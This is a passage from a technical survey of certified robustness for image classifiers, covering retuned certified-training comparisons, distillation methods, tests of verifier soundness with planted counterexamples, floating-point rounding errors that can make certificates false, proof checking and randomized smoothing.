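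Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole trade-off curves instead. They tested interval training, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN for the final bounds and intervals for the hidden layers. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training trials, varying settings such as the learning rate, training radius and attack strength. Fast, incomplete verifiers guided the searches. They kept the settings that no other trial beat on one measure without doing worse on the other, removed near-duplicates, and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

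The table compares some of their results with those in the papers they cite for each method. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Method | Dataset and radius | Earlier paper | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24%, 62.84% | 81.96%, 64.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.52%, 53.97% | 76.78%, 59.86% |
| Interval training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94%, 34.97% | 52.59%, 35.09% |
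| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.35%, 35.44% | 55.29%, 34.49% |
| SABR | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85%, 20.46% | 40.61%, 28.86% |

Poor tuning had therefore lowered some older results, which made newer methods look like larger advances than they were. At the smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP still had the best curves. SABR was better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy.

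At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best combined curve, and they differed little. Interval training reached 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026, less than one percentage point higher. Over roughly the same period, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench rose from 66.56% to 73.71%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress in interval-based training has stalled at larger radii.

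Their results are probably somewhat optimistic because, like earlier researchers, they chose the settings using the test images. When they used separate validation images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's curve was worse. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant.

On CIFAR-10, reducing the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the final curves unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

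### Learning from a network trained against attacks

CC-Dist and AD-CERT both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a CNN-7 trained against PGD attacks. It is accurate and resists attacks but is hard to verify. The student has the same architecture and learns from the teacher using a loss that also includes interval bounds.

CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. It penalizes the distance between the teacher's features on the original image and a range of possible student features. This range lies between the student's features on an attacked image and the student's interval bounds. At 2/255, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy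 was too small to distinguish from chance.

AD-CERT trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities instead. It replaces L_adv in MTL-IBP with a measure of the distance between the student's probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the original. If the teacher gives 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the student's score for "cat" should ideally exceed its score for "dog" by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because its loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the student's loss smoother.

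The student's training has to include attacked images. When Melis and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher only on unaltered images, without interval bounds, its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

They also compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teacher, software and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. However, both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist network had reached 64.60%. AD-CERT's published 65.08% is only about half a point higher than that, a difference similar to the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw between seeds.

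The controlled comparison does not establish which network is more robust. CC-Dist's true robust accuracy is between 59.80%, its certified accuracy, and 69.97%, its accuracy under attack. AD-CERT's is between 65.20% and 68.38%, which is within CC-Dist's range. The verifier could certify AD-CERT's network on more inputs, but CC-Dist's network may be just as robust or more so.

### Veriphi's 94% certification rate

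*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) appears to contradict these results. It reports 94% certification for a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD and concludes that adversarial training is more effective than interval training on complex datasets.

The PGD-trained network's 94% applies to a radius of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step, so the original is the only 8-bit image within that radius. A network with ordinary training reached 82% at the same radius. At 0.008, which is close to 2/255, the PGD-trained network's figure fell to 58%.

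Deshmukh and colleagues tested 512 random images at each radius, so the 94% figure has a sampling error of only about one point. A bigger problem is that they call the measure "verified accuracy" but don't report clean accuracy, which leaves the denominator unclear. If 94% were the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, this small network would classify at least 94% of unaltered images correctly, more than RobustBench's leader does. The figure more likely covers only correctly classified images, or counts any answer certified not to change, even a wrong one. In either case, it would not be comparable with the certified accuracies above.

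Veriphi's interval-trained network is also a weak baseline. Its certification rate was 0% at 0.008, whereas other researchers have certified about 56% of images at 2/255 (about 0.008) with interval training on CNN-7. The difference may come from Veriphi's architecture, a small network that applies the same layers repeatedly, or from its training settings.

A more serious concern is that the reported rate for the interval-trained MNIST network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A certificate at 0.08 also covers 0.01, so the true robust share cannot rise with the radius. Random sampling cannot explain a 60-point difference. Unless the figures come from different networks, something is wrong with the verification or with how the results were counted. *Veriphi* is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training makes networks easy to certify.

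### Whether uncertain labels limit certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that certified accuracy has a limit that no training method can exceed. Some images are ambiguous, such as a photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier, which always chooses the most probable class, will get some of these wrong. Its error rate is called the Bayes error:

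β = E[1 − maxₖ p(k | x)]

Here p(k | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k, and E is the average over all images.

Now replace each image with a random point from its perturbation set. A classifier that is robust at the original image must also be right at the random point. If β′ is the Bayes error for these altered images, then

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy on randomly altered images ≤ 1 − β′

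Altering the images mixes neighbouring classes, and Zhang and Sun found that this increased the Bayes error on every dataset they studied. They derived a tighter bound by considering the boundaries between classes. If the perturbation sets of two images from different classes overlap, no classifier can be robust on both, because it would have to give two answers at the same point. For CIFAR-10, their bound is 67.49%, which they compared with SABR's 62.84% at 2/255.

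The bound depends on class probabilities that nobody knows. CIFAR-10 gives one label per image, and its 60,000 images cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space. Zhang and Sun must therefore estimate how likely each class is and how much the classes overlap. If they overestimate the overlap, the bound will be too low.

Several attack accuracies are above 67.49%, including the RobustBench leader's 73.71% at the larger radius of 8/255. These don't disprove the estimated bound, but if it is correct, AutoAttack must have missed counterexamples for at least 6% of the test images on that network. A certified accuracy above 67.49% would be much stronger evidence against the bound. For the competition's CNN-7 at 2/255, certifying 146 of the 658 undecided images would be enough to exceed 67.49%.

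Even if the bound is correct, it cannot explain why certified training reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does. The Bayes error depends on the data and the radius, so it limits both methods equally. The bound also leaves most of the shortfall at 8/255 unexplained unless its value at that radius is far below 67.49%.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the same idea to a weaker requirement, that the network correctly classify most altered versions of an image rather than all of them. This limit is less restrictive because it corresponds to full robustness within a much smaller perturbation set.

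### When a low certification rate comes from the network

A better verifier can add certificates only for undecided images. For AD-CERT at 8/255, 46.3% of test images are misclassified, 17.0% have a counterexample and less than 1% are undecided. Its low certified accuracy of 35.84% is therefore due almost entirely to the network rather than the verifier.

About 42% of images are undecided for De Palma's PGD-trained network at the same radius. Some may have counterexamples that AutoAttack missed, and others may be robust but too hard to certify. Results from a small PGD-trained MNIST network suggest that many could be robust, since Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed only 3% of the known vulnerable images there. But that network had sparse weights and far fewer units than CNN-7, so the same may not be true of CNN-7.

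More attempts at verification would help to settle this. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of approximately zero for their own PGD-trained teachers, but they tried to certify only the first ten images for each. If those were a random sample, zero certificates out of ten would be compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Running a stronger verifier on the same network can show how much a weaker one missed. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several networks with published settings and verified them with CROWN alone. At 2/255, CROWN certified 46.29% of images for SABR, whereas the original paper reported 62.84% with a complete verifier. At 8/255, the choice of verifier mattered much less, with 34.47% certified by CROWN and 35.13% reported in the original paper.

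A weak verifier can also rank training methods in the wrong order. At 2/255, CROWN certified 53.21% of images for the interval-trained network, about seven points more than for the SABR network. But the interval-trained network classified only 57.50% of images correctly under attack, so no sound verifier could certify more than that, and the complete verifier certified a larger share for SABR.

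## Testing whether certificates are correct

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the certificates are correct. For CNN-7 at radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 6,604 of 10,000 images. If 100 of those certificates were false, the guaranteed share would fall from 66.04% to 65.04%. False certificates can come from bugs in the verifier or from rounding in the verifier's or the network's computations.

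If an attack finds a counterexample for a certified input, the certificate is wrong. But attacks can miss counterexamples, so researchers also test verifiers on problems whose answers they know in advance.

### Planted counterexamples

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, introduced SoundnessBench, a collection of small networks that they trained to contain counterexamples that attacks miss. If a verifier certifies one of the affected inputs, it has a bug. They built the collection in four steps:

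1. Draw a random input x, with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and give it a random label.
2. Choose a second point that differs from x in every coordinate by 98% to 100% of the radius, and give it a different label.
3. Train a network to give the second point its different label. At the same time, train it against PGD, so that the rest of the perturbation set keeps the original label.
4. Attack the finished network, and discard x if any attack succeeds.

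The two goals in step 3 conflict, so Zhou and colleagues adjusted the training. They stopped rewarding the wrong label once its score led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. They also trained on attack results from the last 300 passes through the data, since training on only the newest results tended to undo earlier progress.

The planted point is close to a corner of the perturbation set. With 25 coordinates, a uniformly random point has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being within 2% of the set's radius from that corner in every coordinate. PGD follows gradients, so it does not rely on chance alone, but Tjeng and colleagues had already found that it often fails when the nearest counterexample is close to the edge of the set.

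For step 4, Zhou and colleagues used AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. These attacks found no counterexample for 206 of the 260 inputs with planted counterexamples, which were spread across 26 networks. On those 206 inputs, accuracy under strong attack is 100%, but true robust accuracy is zero. This shows that a network can withstand far more attack effort than most evaluations use and still be vulnerable. It doesn't show how often attacks fail on ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to produce this result and removed the cases where the training failed.

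The collection also includes inputs with no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume that every input is vulnerable.

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 vulnerable inputs, with 100 seconds per input, and found false certificates from three of them:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** each falsely certified up to 10 inputs, depending on the settings. All of these were on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace groups of neighbouring values with their mean.
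- **Marabou**, in its 2023 version, falsely certified 29 inputs. Ten were on a network with smooth activation functions, and 19 were on two vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates, but neither could run on the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the same software library to compute bounds, and Zhou and colleagues think that both inherited one bug from it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

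Passing the test is also limited evidence that a verifier is correct. A verifier passes if it runs out of time on a vulnerable input, because it has not certified that input. On some of the harder networks, none of the four verifiers could certify even the inputs without planted counterexamples. They may have issued no false certificates there only because they rarely reached a result.

### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

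The competition's 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 problems on two networks. The results below come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Certificates | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple, the baseline that runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting, found no counterexamples in the 60 problems, although at least 45 contain one. The choice of search also affects the percentage of problems certified among those with no counterexample found. α,β-CROWN's 14 certificates cover 23% of the 60 problems for which SuperSimple found no counterexample, but 93% of the 15 for which α,β-CROWN itself found none.

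On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN typically took less than a second to issue a certificate and 20 to 30 seconds to find a counterexample. CORA certified the same number of problems as α,β-CROWN and received no penalties, but it found none of the 45 counterexamples. These results are typical of a sound verifier with a weak search for counterexamples.

A tool receives a penalty for a false certificate or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's penalty was almost certainly for an invalid counterexample, because no other tool settled that problem, and under the competition's rules a certificate counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT's eight penalties were all on problems for which α,β-CROWN had a valid counterexample, so they could be for false certificates, invalid counterexamples or a mixture. Another tool, Agate, received 955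 penalties across the competition's main track, and its developer reports that its counterexamples were invalid because of a late bug in the code for writing them out.

α,β-CROWN issued 1,982 certificates across the main track, and no other tool refuted any of them. This is reassuring, but the other tools could expose a false certificate only by finding a counterexample, and many of them search in similar ways.

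Tools also received penalties on ordinary trained networks. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties and the tool nnenum received 54 on a set of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 without a penalty.

### Logic problems with known answers

Edoardo Manino built the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose known answers come from logic. He generated 100 random formulas, half of which are satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values makes them true. He then converted each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

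Each input stands for a variable and can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). One half of the network evaluates the formula, which is a list of clauses that must all be true. A ReLU unit can test a clause such as "a or b or not c" by computing

ReLU(c − a − b)

For inputs of 0 and 1, the result is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The other half of the network detects values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) could do this, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the ends. A counterexample is then a set of values that satisfies the formula, so the property is violated exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

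α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool called Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. PyRAT answered 89 and left the others undecided. NNV and N2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable cases. SuperSimple answered 65 correctly and received 14 penalties, all on satisfiable formulas. Rounding may explain some of these. In an encoding like the one above, a satisfying set of values meets the property's limits exactly, so even a tiny numerical error can change the verdict.

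NeuralSAT got a perfect score on SAT ReLU but eight penalties on SoundnessBench, which shows that one such test is not enough. SAT ReLU has only fully connected networks with a single hidden layer, so it cannot expose a bug in the code for convolution, pooling or attention layers.

### 200 disputed certificates for vision transformers

Most benchmarks have no known answers, so a large disagreement between verifiers on the competition's vision-transformer benchmark remains unresolved. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which covers 200 images, 100 for each of two small networks, and removed the images on which PGD succeeded. In 2026, a tool called ACT certified all 200, followed by α,β-CROWN with 123, Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. No tool found a counterexample for any image, so there was no evidence to overturn ACT's extra certificates.

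One reason for caution is that Marabou certified every image in the same benchmark in 2023, but those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. Another is that ACT was much weaker than α,β-CROWN on some other image benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, for example, ACT certified 35 images and α,β-CROWN certified 127.

ACT's count could still be correct. The images had survived PGD with 1,000 restarts, and both networks were trained mainly with PGD at a radius at least as large as the test radius, so all 200 images could well be robust. ACT may simply have tighter bounds for transformers. Its developers also describe a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but finding none doesn't prove the bounds are right.

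In the competition report, the α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that its filtering may prevent the benchmark from revealing unsound verifiers. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench in 2026. The original SoundnessBench contains 20 planted counterexamples in vision transformers, which would be useful for testing ACT's transformer code.

### Rounding errors on ordinary networks

A verifier without bugs can still issue a false certificate because of rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, or float32, keeps about seven decimal digits, and most operations round their result. Because of this rounding, the verifier may miscalculate its bounds, and the network may produce different scores from the exact ones that the proof describes.

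Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied errors in the verifier's calculation. They took certified radii from existing methods, for ordinary models and inputs, and searched for counterexamples just inside those radii, using Euclidean distance. They found counterexamples for more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% of inputs to a linear classifier on MNIST, and up to 15% of inputs to an MNIST neural network. The neural network's radii came from the verifier of Wang and colleagues.

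These rates come from a test that calculated the length of each change in ordinary floating point, so rounding could also make a change look shorter than it was. When Jin and colleagues instead used a guaranteed upper bound on the length, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

Such failures may have little effect on certified accuracy. Some counterexamples were inside the certified radius only by an amount in the 13th decimal place. With errors that small, a certificate at a fixed test radius is at risk only if the image's computed radius almost equals that test radius. However, the numerical errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is therefore not a reliable fix, and they showed that counterexamples could remain even after subtracting 0.1.

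Their remedy is rounded interval arithmetic. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up after every operation. The exact result always lies between them, so the lower limit of the radius is safe to use. PyRAT uses this arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

Careful arithmetic in the verifier does not remove rounding from the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this alone could make certificates false. The certifier in the study, by Tobler and colleagues, calculates with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified the program. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance. An input is certified at radius ε if, for every wrong class,

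m(x) > Lε

where m(x) is the correct class's lead over that wrong class. The constant L applies to the whole input space and usually overstates how much the margin can fall near a particular image. It therefore seemed possible that this safety margin would absorb any rounding.

Murray searched for counterexamples in three networks, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stopped after finding 30 for each. The counterexamples were at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any radius of practical interest. The radii depended on the precision of the arithmetic, and rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ when the networks ran in half precision (float16).

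Murray then ran a more realistic test with unmodified test images, standard radii and ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found no false certificates on any of the three networks. Rounding errors were tiny, and most certified images passed the certification test by a comfortable margin. This result does not prove that all the certificates are true, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters for networks like these at the usual radii.

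### Networks altered to mislead a verifier

Someone who controls a network's weights can make its rounding errors much larger while barely changing the exact scores the certifier uses. Murray did this to the same three networks. The MNIST network's accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 MNIST test images at the standard radius, but Murray's search found counterexamples for 24 of them. The search also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These are minimum counts because the search could have missed others.

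The certifier was formally verified and worked as intended, but its correctness proof assumed that the network computes in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network does not.

In earlier work, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that a complete verifier certified as robust despite their hidden vulnerabilities. Szász and colleagues explain that this work exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimization solver. Bound-propagation verifiers that round carefully do not have this weakness.

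Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit the order or precision of a machine's calculations, and even careful rounding in the verifier is not enough to guard against them. The researchers distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular machine.

A verifier's limits can exclude the result a machine computes if the two add terms in different orders. For example, if a verifier adds the terms of 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, every step is exact, so rounded interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit of 1. A machine that adds them in another order can get 0.

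Verifying the network in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. A verifier could in principle check every order of addition, but there are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers two at a time. On parallel hardware, the order may also change between runs. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as one route to practical soundness. It keeps a fixed number of digits after the point and has a known limit on rounding error.

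These results matter most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues assume an attacker who knows enough about the machine that will run the network. The failures do not show that a similar share of certificates is false for networks trained in the usual way. Jin and colleagues' results apply to ordinary models, but the counterexamples they found were close to the edge of the certified region.

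### Counterexamples near the decision boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is genuine. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 competition required inputs to satisfy a problem's limits exactly but allowed a small tolerance on outputs.

The organizers checked every counterexample by recalculating the network's output from the input, ignoring the output values that tools had submitted. They ran every check on an ordinary processor with the same version of a standard program for running neural networks.

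Suppose a property fails when the margin is zero or less, and the submitted input is within the limits:

| Recalculated margin | Result for the tool | Can it overturn another tool's certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.00003 | Full points | Yes |
| 0.00003 | Full points | No |
| 0.0002 | Penalty | No |

The middle row shows the output tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which allows for cases where a tool calculates a margin slightly below zero and the reference program calculates one slightly above.

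These rules make the scoring reproducible, but they cannot settle every borderline case. The reference program also rounds, while most verifiers prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic. A correct certificate could therefore be marked wrong because of a counterexample that exists only in the reference program's arithmetic. The same input might satisfy the property on a different machine.

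### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's solution is to include the network's rounding error in the certificate. Increasing L would not work, because rounding can make the scores jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray keeps L for the exact network and adds two error terms:

m(x) > Lε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ is an upper bound on how far rounding can shift the margin at the original input, and E₂ is the same bound for every other input within the radius. For example, suppose the margin is 0.50, L is 4 and ε is 0.1. The original test requires a margin above 0.40, so the input passes. Error terms of 0.03 each raise the requirement to 0.46, which the input still meets, but error terms of 0.06 each raise it to 0.52, and the input is no longer certified.

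The error terms come from a worst-case analysis of each layer, which also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Before deployment, developers can tighten these terms by running the network in double precision and measuring some quantities they would otherwise have to assume.

The table gives the certified accuracy of six networks running in float32. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. The radii are Euclidean, so a radius of 0.3 on MNIST allows each pixel to change by only about 0.011 if all pixels change equally.

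| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

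Allowing for rounding lowers certified robustness by less than four percentage points on five of the networks, but by 19 points on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs compared with the radius. Larger inputs allow larger rounding errors, and the original test tolerates less error when the radius is smaller. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network.

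The lost CIFAR-10 certificates may be correct. Murray's search had found no false certificate on that network at the standard radius, so most of the 19-point loss probably comes from a cautious error bound. Still, the method cannot justify these certificates for the network as it actually runs.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had already refuted, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the three altered networks. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network that took up to about three minutes. Allowing for rounding removed no certificates in float64, but in float16 the certifier could not certify any input.

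Murray compared the method with ERAN, which Murray believes is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding on networks of this size. In exact arithmetic, ERAN certified 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images, more than Murray's method did. With float32 rounding included, it certified only 3.00%, even though Murray deliberately undercounted its rounding errors. ERAN adds an error for each multiplication in its analysis, and these errors build up through the layers. The comparison isn't exact, because ERAN limits the change to each pixel, while Murray's method limits the Euclidean size of the whole change. Murray gave ERAN a smaller perturbation set that fits inside the Euclidean one, which should have made certification easier.

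The method has only been tested on fully connected ReLU networks, and it assumes that the machine follows standard rounding rules. Murray notes that the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. Their certification rates would probably fall if they had to allow for rounding, but results from one kind of verifier cannot show by how much.

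### Proofs that another program can check

Murray checked the mathematical theory with Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. AI tools helped write the Rocq proofs, and Murray reviewed the definitions, assumptions and final theorems because Rocq cannot check whether they are relevant. But the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that Rocq has not verified. Murray tested its exact-arithmetic part against Tobler and colleagues' verified program and got identical results on three networks. A bug in the Python code could still produce a false certificate.

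Formally verifying a large tool such as α,β-CROWN would be much harder, because it combines many algorithms and runs on graphics processors. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof for each certificate, and a smaller program can check it. A certificate that passes this check is reliable even if the verifier has bugs, provided the checker is correct.

For the one-input network with margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), such a proof could record the split at x = 0 and the lower bound of 0.5 on each half. A checker has to confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and that both bounds are correct. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split.

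The same approach could work for the larger proofs that branch and bound produces. The verifier would record the tree of splits, along with the slopes and β values behind each final bound. Finding good values takes a long search, but the bound is valid for any slope between 0 and 1 and any β of at least zero. The checker could therefore skip the search and recalculate each bound once, with careful rounding. Ren and colleagues' trees averaged between 163 and 2,535 nodes, so many proofs would probably be a manageable size. Harder problems can produce far larger trees, and no known proof format avoids this in every case.

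A checked proof would resolve the disagreement over the 200 vision-transformer images, because ACT's certificates would no longer depend on its code being correct. It would not by itself account for rounding in the deployed network, because checking a proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not extend the proof to rounded computations.

Researchers have worked on proof-producing verifiers since at least 2022, and in 2026 a team including NeuralSAT's developers published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. In 2026, the competition required a tool to supply a counterexample when it reported a violation, but not a proof when it reported that a property held.

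## Statistical certificates and larger models

Exact verification becomes too slow as networks grow. VGG-16, one of the largest image classifiers in the 2026 competition, has 138 million parameters, and its benchmark contains only 18 problems. For large networks, researchers usually run the network on many random inputs and derive a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods high-probability, to distinguish them from exact methods such as interval bound propagation. The best known is randomized smoothing, which needs only the network's outputs and works with almost any architecture.

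### How randomized smoothing works

Smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing network f. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, describe the usual certification method, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

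1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on a large new set of noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often it returns A. Using new copies keeps the choice of A from biasing the count.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the true probability of A. With the usual error rate α = 0.001, this limit is too high in at most one run out of 1,000.
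4. If p is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise, certify that g returns A for every image within the Euclidean distance R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat". The lower limit p is 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is 1.26, and the certified radius is 0.63. If f had classified 90 of only 100 copies as "cat", p would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38, because a smaller sample puts the lower limit further below the observed 90%.

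The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The probability of "cat" falls fastest if all the "cat" answers lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker heads straight for the other side. It then drops from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and no other arrangement of answers with the same p loses more. In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves a probability of at least 0.75, and a move of 0.63 leaves about 0.5. The argument assumes nothing about how f computes its answers.

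The simple formula also assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class. A more precise version, which Cullen and colleagues give, uses an upper limit q on the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this can certify an image even when p is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.18, whereas the simple method would abstain.

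### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. PGD can find a counterexample for the base classifier f well inside the certified radius without contradicting the certificate, because one misclassified image need not change the majority vote around it. Certified accuracy for g and attack accuracy for f therefore do not give lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of either classifier. An attack must change the vote itself to give a valid upper bound for g. Testing such an attack requires classifying many noisy copies each time, and a close vote can change when the noise is resampled.

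The radius follows from p by mathematical proof, but p is an estimate that can be too high, so the guarantee is only statistical. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most 10.

Sample size also limits the radius. Even if f gives the same answer on all 100,000 copies, p is only 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. So with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero for every network, even one that never changes its answer.

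### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sun and colleagues compared up to seven ways of training f for smoothing. The table shows the highest certified accuracy in their main results at each Euclidean radius, with the best method and σ chosen separately for each radius. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.3% | 55.8% |
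| 1.0 | 38.9% | 44.0% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| 2.0 | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| 2.5 | 16.1% | 24.6% |

The comparison leaves out methods that remove the noise with a separate pretrained network before classifying the image, and some of these methods have achieved higher figures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) reported 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 using such a denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*.

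A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A Euclidean change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image therefore moves each value by about a third of one 8-bit brightness step on ImageNet and by more than two steps on CIFAR-10. Because of this difference, ImageNet's higher figures at large radii do not mean that its images are easier to protect.

The CIFAR-10 results can be compared with the formal certificates for per-pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the farthest corner of the 2/255 perturbation set is a Euclidean distance of (2/255)·√3072, or 0.43, from the original image. A certificate at radius 0.5 covers that whole set, so the best smoothed classifier in the table has a certified accuracy of at least 59.3% at 2/255, compared with the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified for the competition's CNN-7. At 8/255, the farthest corner is 1.74 away.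 The best smoothed classifier reached 23.1% at radius 1.75, well below AD-CERT's 35.84%.

So smoothing does not improve on formal verification for small per-pixel changes on small images, at least with these training methods. But it also works on ImageNet-sized networks and inputs, which is its advantage.

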